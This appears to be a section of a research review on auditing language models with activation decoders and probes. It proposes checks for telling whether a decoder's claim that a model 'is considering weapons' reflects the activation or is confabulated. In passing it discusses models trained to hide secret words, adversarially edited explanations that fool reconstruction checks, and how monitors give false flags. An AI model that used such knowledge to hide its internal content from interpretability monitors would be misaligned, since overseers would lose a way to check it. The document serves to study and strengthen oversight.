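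Dingeto tried a reward that doesn't depend on the text. He first measured how many specific claims in an NLA's descriptions the reconstruction relies on. He changed each of 1,517 claims to something false, one at a time, and the rebuilt activation became less accurate for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

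He then rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction relied on. The reward went up, but when he repeated the original check, the share of such claims had not risen. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted. A developer who rewarded a decoder for "well-supported" statements about weapons would therefore need a second measure not used in training.

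### Restricting the decoder or retraining the target

Huang and colleagues instead limit what the decoder receives by putting a list of concepts between it and the activation. An encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions and passes on only the 16 that match most strongly. The decoder receives these 16 concepts and the question, but not the activation itself. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't adjust its list to suit it.

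They trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder read activations from 16 tokens of a passage, and the decoder had to predict the next 16. They then kept the encoder fixed and finetuned the decoder on SynthSys. Another system described each concept based on the texts in which that concept was most active.

If this decoder answered "weapons" for prompt B, an auditor could check the answer against the list of concepts. A concept such as "explosives" would support it, while a list with only "poison" and "storage" would suggest that the decoder had added the idea of weapons itself. No other method in this group makes that inference so easy to see. But the list also loses information. Removing the list more than tripled the decoder's success on the most complicated of the three jailbreak disguises. The encoder could also easily drop a link to weapons that had no effect on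 the text, because it learned to pass on whatever helps predict the next few words.

The list can also appear to support the decoder's answers more strongly than it does. Huang and colleagues gave the target 50 harmful requests, which it refused, usually citing the user's safety. When they asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, its answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts, which the researchers count as independent support. But the same description also mentions full stops, so the concept may be active on almost any prompt. Checking whether it is also active on harmless requests would test this.

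Dingeto's solution changes the target model instead of the decoder. While the target trains, small linear predictors read its activations and try to recover facts that the researcher has chosen, such as whether certain words occurred in the recent text. The target learns to minimise

L = L(text) + w · L(predictors)

where L(text) is its ordinary loss for predicting text and w sets how much the predictors count. The target is thereby pushed to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can find.

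Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with 64 chosen words. The loss in ordinary performance was too small to distinguish from zero. When he trained a new NLA on the modified model, 44% of the words it named occurred in the text, compared with 6% for a normally trained model. A probe did better, separating true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the normal model. The improvement applied only to the chosen words and faded within a few hundred steps of further finetuning unless the predictors stayed in place.

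A developer could choose weapons as one of these facts, but would have to allow for how rare weapons are in ordinary text. When Dingeto used 512 mostly rare words, the predictors at first achieved a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent. Giving "present" and "absent" equal weight fixed this.

The label problem would remain, though. The predictors learn from what the text contains, so prompt B would count as an example without weapons, and training would push the target to represent it that way. Finding weapons content in such a model would also be weaker evidence of how it handles a conversation, because the model would have been trained to keep that content available. Dingeto found that changing the stored facts hardly affected the model's behaviour.

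### A proposed training set

These results suggest a way to build a training set for weapons, though nobody appears to have tested the whole proposal. Its main feature is that the same text appears both with and without weapons content in the target's internal state, so the decoder can't determine the answer just by recovering the text.

| | Text about weapons (prompt A) | Text not about weapons (prompt D) |
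|---|---|---|
| Weapons in the state | Ordinary model | Model with a planted weapons topic, or ordinary model with a weapons vector added |
| No weapons in the state | Ordinary model with the weapons direction removed | Ordinary model |

When the four cells are the same size, knowing the text leaves the answer completely uncertain, so H(Y | T) is one bit, its maximum. A decoder that always answered "weapons" would be right half the time, and so would one that relied on text inversion.

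The labels are least reliable for examples with prompt A and no weapons in the state. Removing the direction a probe has learned may leave weapons information in another form, so a researcher should keep only those examples in which a newly trained probe detects none. The decoder might also learn that a damaged activation means "no weapons". To prevent this, the researcher should include other examples with an unrelated direction removed and "weapons" still as the answer. For the same reason, the researcher should add vectors for poison, fire or war novels to some activations from prompt D, with those topics as the right answers.

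The planted topics need similar controls. The decoder needs several separately finetuned models with a weapons topic and several with harmless topics, or it could learn to answer "weapons" for any finetuned model. It should start from the ordinary model, because Fornasiere and colleagues found that an oracle built from a model with a fixation tends to miss that fixation.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* provides useful conditions for collecting activations from such models. Its Taboo models give a hint about their secret word, refuse to reveal it, write a fixed or uninformative text, think about the word without revealing it, or answer an unrelated request. For weapons, the fixed text would be the bakery sentence. This condition would be the most valuable because every model writes the same words. The unrelated requests are better for testing than for training, because a model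 with a planted weapons topic may not represent weapons at all while explaining how to bake bread, and the label "weapons" would then teach the decoder to guess.

The decoder must be allowed to answer "cannot tell" and needs training examples where that is correct. Some can be questions about text that comes after the activation. If the decoder reads a token before the user names a product, it has no way to determine which product that will be. In Dingeto's artificial scenarios, ordinary verbalizers made confident claims about such later content and were right no more often than chance. Other examples can come from sampling the target's continuation repeatedly from the same point. If it sometimes refuses and sometimes helps, "cannot tell" is the right answer about which it will do next. Both kinds of example should cover many subjects, or the decoder may learn to answer "cannot tell" whenever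 a question mentions weapons.

Because the researcher knows the intended answers, rewards wouldn't have to depend on a judge's impression. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "cannot tell" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A decoder that is right with probability p should then answer only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, the decoder should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, so the questions must allow it to say "cannot tell". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* sometimes told its oracle to answer with one of two words, which makes the scores easy to compare but rules out that response.

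Finally, some topics must stay out of the training. Huang and colleagues trained on 78 of the 80 user attributes in SynthSys and tested on the other two, age and gender. A researcher could likewise train one decoder on many topics but not weapons, and a second on the same topics plus weapons. If the first could find weapons in the activations from the bakery sentence, it would have learned to read a topic it was never trained to report. The second should find them more often. The researcher should then test both on activations from ordinary models given questions about fireworks, rat poison and detective novels, none of which appeared in either training set. If the second decoder reported weapons there much more often than the first, and a probe for weapons found nothing, the extra training would mainly have taught it to say the word "weapons".

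## How to test a single statement about weapons

Suppose an activation decoder reads the target model's activations on prompt B, the question about storing pesticide, and outputs "the model is considering weapons". This sentence may be a readout, meaning that it depends on weapons content in the activation. Or it may be a confabulation, meaning that the activation doesn't support it and "weapons" came from the auditor's question or the decoder's knowledge.

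The other prompts are controls. If a decoder can't tell the treaty question (A) from the plain bakery sentence (D), it is useless for B. The bakery sentence with weapons in mind (C) tests whether the decoder can detect weapons when the words it reads don't mention them.

Before running any checks, the auditor should write down the question, the layer, the tokens and what counts as a mention of weapons. "Dangerous chemicals" shouldn't count, because the phrase also covers pesticides. The decoder then produces perhaps 20 outputs for each of several rewordings of a prompt, and the auditor compares how often each set mentions weapons. The table shows the expected result of each check.

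| Check | If the sentence is a readout | If it is a confabulation | What the readout result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply no activation | "Weapons" disappears | "Weapons" remains if it came from the question | Only that the output depends on the activation |
| Swap in an activation from another prompt | Mentions appear for A but not for D or other poisons | Mentions appear for D or other poisons too | On A, that the text mentions weapons; on B, weakly, that the activation carries information about them |
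| Give a text-only model the same words | The decoder mentions weapons in cases where the text-only model doesn't | Both mention weapons about equally often | The activation carries information about weapons |
| Compare C with D | More mentions on C | No difference | On C, the activation carries information about weapons |
| Compare neutral and leading questions | Mentions appear with both | Mentions appear only with the leading question | Weakly, that the activation carries information about weapons |
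| Run a separately trained probe | B scores higher than other questions about poisons | B scores no higher | The activation carries information about weapons |
| Steer the topic down and decode again | Mentions disappear | Mentions remain | The activation carries information about weapons |
| Steer the topic up or down and read the target's answer | The answer changes in the expected way, if the target uses the information | No change | The model uses the information |

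None of these results would show that the model aims at something involving weapons.

### Removing or swapping the activation

An auditor can run an activation oracle without an activation by leaving the placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and adding nothing to them. Some outputs may still mention weapons, and the share that do is the baseline for later results.

The baseline can be well above chance. In their test on harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues also scored whether each method identified the category of harm. An activation oracle scored 0.63, and answers produced without any text or activation scored 0.26. The ten categories were equally common, so always naming the same one should have scored about 0.10. The oracle's 0.63 is therefore less impressive than it would be against a baseline of 0.10. Their category for physical harm also combined weapons with violence and dangerous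 substances, so a correct answer wouldn't show whether a request involved a weapon or a pesticide.

For the swap, the auditor keeps the question and replaces the activation from B with others, such as those from D, a bread recipe and a question about rat poison. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) shows how much such a comparison can change the meaning of an answer. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo then took activations from just before the model made its recommendation, gave them to a published oracle and asked, "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

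On activations from eight unrelated prompts, the oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 clear cases. Because "drive" was its default answer, it was weak evidence about the car wash. "Walk" was stronger evidence, because the oracle gave it for 15 of the 22 car-wash responses but only 4 of the 23 unrelated cases. If a decoder answered "weapons" by default when asked about hazards, that answer on B would be equally weak evidence.

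Jo also checked whether the oracle was only repeating nearby words. In eight cases the activations came from words that included "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and the oracle answered "walk" in five of them. However, the oracle started as a copy of the model that made the mistake, so it could have recovered the question about the car wash and made the same mistake itself. Similarly, a decoder could recover "pesticide" and add the connection to weapons itself. The swap check can't detect this, because the answer would still change with the activation.

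Decoding the key word by itself can help show whether that word alone accounts for a statement. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations of three words from an analogy and tested whether an NLA's descriptions named the fourth. They also had the NLA describe the third word alone. In analogies where those descriptions never mentioned the fourth word, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined vector still did, so the third word alone couldn't explain the result. An auditor could decode "pesticide" on its own in the same way. If those descriptions mentioned "weapons" as often as the descriptions of B did, the mention on B wouldn't be evidence of how the target handled the storage question.

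### A reader without activations

The auditor next gives an ordinary language model the text of prompt B and the same question that the decoder received. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the reason for this check, which is that if the transcript settles a claim, a monitor that reads activations can't do better on it than one that reads the transcript. The text of A settles that the subject is weapons, but whether the target connected the pesticide with weapons can't be determined from the text of B.

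If the ordinary model mentions weapons on B as often as the decoder does, the auditor has learned from the decoder only what a reader could have guessed from the prompt. The decoder's sentence may still be true, because the target is also a language model and may have made the same association.

Li and colleagues compared decoders with ordinary models using McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails. An auditor could do the same with 100 questions about household chemicals. Suppose only the decoder mentioned weapons on 12 questions, and only the ordinary model did on 3. If the two were equally likely to mention weapons, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time.

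Even a clear lead for the decoder could come from its training. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the Llama decoder and the ordinary copy had the same average score, but the decoder was better at naming athletes' sports (84% compared with 76%). Practice with this kind of question may explain such a gap. The best comparison is therefore a text-only model trained on the decoder's own questions, which Bauer and colleagues briefly tried.

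### The same words on C and D

For this check, the decoder reads only the tokens of the bakery sentence, which are identical on C and D. This test is hard because an earlier oracle gave the same answer in nearly every identical-token comparison. A decoder that passes can detect a topic that is missing from the words it reads, which makes its sentence on B more credible.

The auditor should also include the version that mentions weapons only in passing before asking for the copy. If weapons come up equally often in the decoder's output on this version and on C, the decoder has detected the topic but not whether the target was keeping it in mind.

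The auditor must run the check with the same decoder that produced the sentence on B, because one decoder can often miss what another detects. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that, in one set of Taboo models, the oracle built from the ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time, while oracles built from models with that same word named it only 35% of the time. If a decoder misses weapons on C, its failure to mention them on B is little evidence that they are absent there.

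### Changing the question

An auditor can ask the decoder a neutral question, such as "What is the model thinking about?", and a leading one, such as "Which weapon is the model considering?" If "weapons" appears only in the decoder's answer to the leading question, the auditor has good reason to suspect that it came from the question.

However, a neutral question can fail even when the answer is easy to find. Jo gave the oracle activations that included the words of the target's recommendation to walk, and changed only the question:

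| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

In 14 out of 16 cases with the most open question, the oracle missed an answer that was in the text it was reading. An auditor should therefore try the neutral question on A first. If the oracle doesn't mention weapons there, the auditor can't conclude anything if it also doesn't mention them on B.

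A question that offers two options is a reasonable compromise if the auditor asks it in both orders, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. For weapons, an auditor could ask whether the model is considering weapons or safety, and calculate

d = ½ · [(s_weapons − s_safety) in one order + (s_weapons − s_safety) in the other]

where s is the score the oracle gives to each word before choosing one. The average removes a preference for the last option but not a general preference for "weapons". So the auditor should compare d on B with d on questions about other poisons, not with zero.

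Trying many wordings and keeping the one that produces "weapons" would invalidate the test. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each of their secret-keeping tests and chose between them on a separate set of prompts. An auditor can likewise choose a question using A and D, then use only that question on B.

### A probe and a steering vector

The auditor applies a weapons probe, trained with harmless texts about poisons as counterexamples, to the activation behind the decoder's sentence.

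The probe must match the exact version of the target. Dingeto found that probes fell to nearly chance accuracy after the target had trained for another 1,500 steps. The information was still there, and a simple conversion between the old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy. A low score from an outdated probe would therefore not be evidence against the decoder.

A probe may also fail against text that someone has designed to deceive. Dingeto had an adversary edit explanations so that they were false but still gave good reconstructions. In a model trained to keep the relevant facts readable, a probe still separated the false claims from true ones with an AUC of 0.95. In a normally trained model, the AUC was 0.51, which is no better than chance. This is a reason not to rely on a single probe, even though a confabulation about pesticide is not a deliberate lie.

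Steering begins with a weapons direction w, the average difference between activations on texts about weapons and on similar texts about poisons. To strengthen the topic, the auditor replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + α · w

and increases α in steps. To weaken it, the auditor removes the part of h that lies along w. Both changes should happen at a layer before the one the decoder reads, so that the decoder doesn't simply describe the added vector. A random vector of the same length serves as a control.

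Strengthening the topic on D mainly tests the decoder, which should mention weapons more often as α rises, while weakening it on B tests the sentence. If the decoder still outputs "weapons" after the topic is removed, it probably inferred weapons from "pesticide", though a new probe should confirm that no information about weapons remains in another form.

These changes can also provide evidence about the word "considering", which a reconstruction test can't do, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues. On B, the auditor could compare the storage advice with and without the weapons direction, or ask a follow-up question about why the product needs a locked cupboard. If the advice changes in a way that an equally strong push along a poison direction doesn't produce, the target was probably using the information about weapons. The edited NLA descriptions changed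 Claude's choice of numbers, which shows that such effects are possible, but that setting was easily disturbed.

### Ten samples that agree

A decoder chooses its words partly at random, so the same activation may yield "weapons" in one output and "safety" in the next. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues filtered out guesses by taking ten samples for each activation and keeping an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed.

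The filter raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of cases. For every 1,000 cases, it kept about 183 of the 466 correct answers and 11 of the 534 wrong ones, so it removed about 60% of the correct answers along with nearly all the errors. An auditor who needs a few reliable leads might accept that, but not one who needs to find every case.

The filter works when wrong guesses vary. A decoder that can't identify the secret word may output "moon", "river" and "gold", so its samples won't agree. But all ten samples come from the same decoder, activation and question, so an error caused by any of these can appear in all of them. Suppose a decoder has a fixed chance of wrongly outputting "weapons" when given an activation about a poison. If the chance is 30% per sample, at least eight of ten samples will agree on "weapons" only 0.2% of the time, so the filter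 will almost always remove the error. If the chance is 90%, they will agree 93% of the time, and the error will usually pass the filter and look reliable.

The 94.3%, like the other Taboo scores, comes from models that all had a secret word, so the share of correct answers could be far lower on ordinary conversations. Before relying on agreement for B, an auditor should run the same filter on questions about rat poison and bleach and count how often the filter keeps "weapons".

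### How many activations to supply

Giving a decoder more of the target's activations can make its answers more accurate. On the backtracking task, the original oracle's average score rose with the number of tokens it read:

| Tokens read | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.94 |
| 50 | 2.10 |

Most of the gain came in the first 20 tokens. Bauer and colleagues also report that invented details became less common, roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied. They think the relevant information is often spread over many tokens, so no single activation contains all of it.

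Taboo is an exception, since a single well-chosen activation worked better there than the whole prompt, perhaps because the other activations added little about the secret word. A link between pesticide and weapons could be spread across several tokens or concentrated at one, and nobody knows which. The auditor should choose one short and one long span in advance and report both results, because searching many spans for a mention of weapons would make a false mention more likely.

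The text-only comparison matters most if the decoder mentions "weapons" for B only when it reads all 50 tokens, because a longer span also makes text inversion easier.

An auditor who reads a span of 50 tokens should count the conversation as one piece of evidence, not 50. Jo took five readings before the recommendation in each response but found that counting them separately would overstate their independence, and so counted each response once in the main comparison.

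### When almost every conversation is harmless

The checks so far apply to one sentence from one conversation. If an auditor runs a decoder on many conversations and investigates every mention of weapons, the rarity of real cases becomes a serious problem.

The following figures are invented. One transcript in 1,000 concerns weapons, and the decoder detects 90% of these. It produces 50 explanations for each transcript, and each explanation of a clean transcript has a 0.5% chance of mentioning weapons falsely. If a single mention is enough to flag a transcript, the share of clean transcripts flagged is

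1 − (1 − 0.005)^50 ≈ 22%

Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 concern weapons, and the decoder flags 90 of them. It also flags about 22,100 of the 99,900 clean transcripts, so only about 0.4% of its flags are correct, even though each explanation is 99.5% reliable on clean text.

Requiring three mentions appears to solve much of the problem. If errors are independent, the chance of three or more false mentions in 50 explanations is about 0.2%, so the decoder would flag about 206 clean transcripts. If it still detected 90 of the real cases, about 30% of the flags would be correct.

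False mentions are unlikely to be independent, because explanations of the same transcript share its subject. Suppose the same average error rate of 0.5% came from only 1% of clean transcripts, such as those about pesticides and fireworks, and half the explanations of each of these mentioned weapons. Nearly all of those 999 transcripts would have at least three false mentions. About 8% of the flags would then be right, whether a flag required one mention or three.

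Detection would probably fall too. If one mention is enough for a flag, a decoder can detect 90% of real cases even when each explanation of a weapons transcript has only a 4.5% chance of mentioning the topic. If the explanations are independent, only about 39 of the 100 weapons transcripts would reach three mentions. The auditor would miss the other 61, and about 16% of the flags would be right. Real weapons content might be even more concentrated, as secret words are in Taboo models.

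An auditor should therefore measure errors for whole transcripts, including many on neighbouring subjects such as pesticides, fireworks and military history. If one transcript in 1,000 is a real case and the decoder detects 90% of real cases, it must flag no more than about 0.09% of clean transcripts for at least half its flags to be right. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, the auditor would need roughly 3,300 clean transcripts from the kind of traffic the decoder will monitor, with no false flags.
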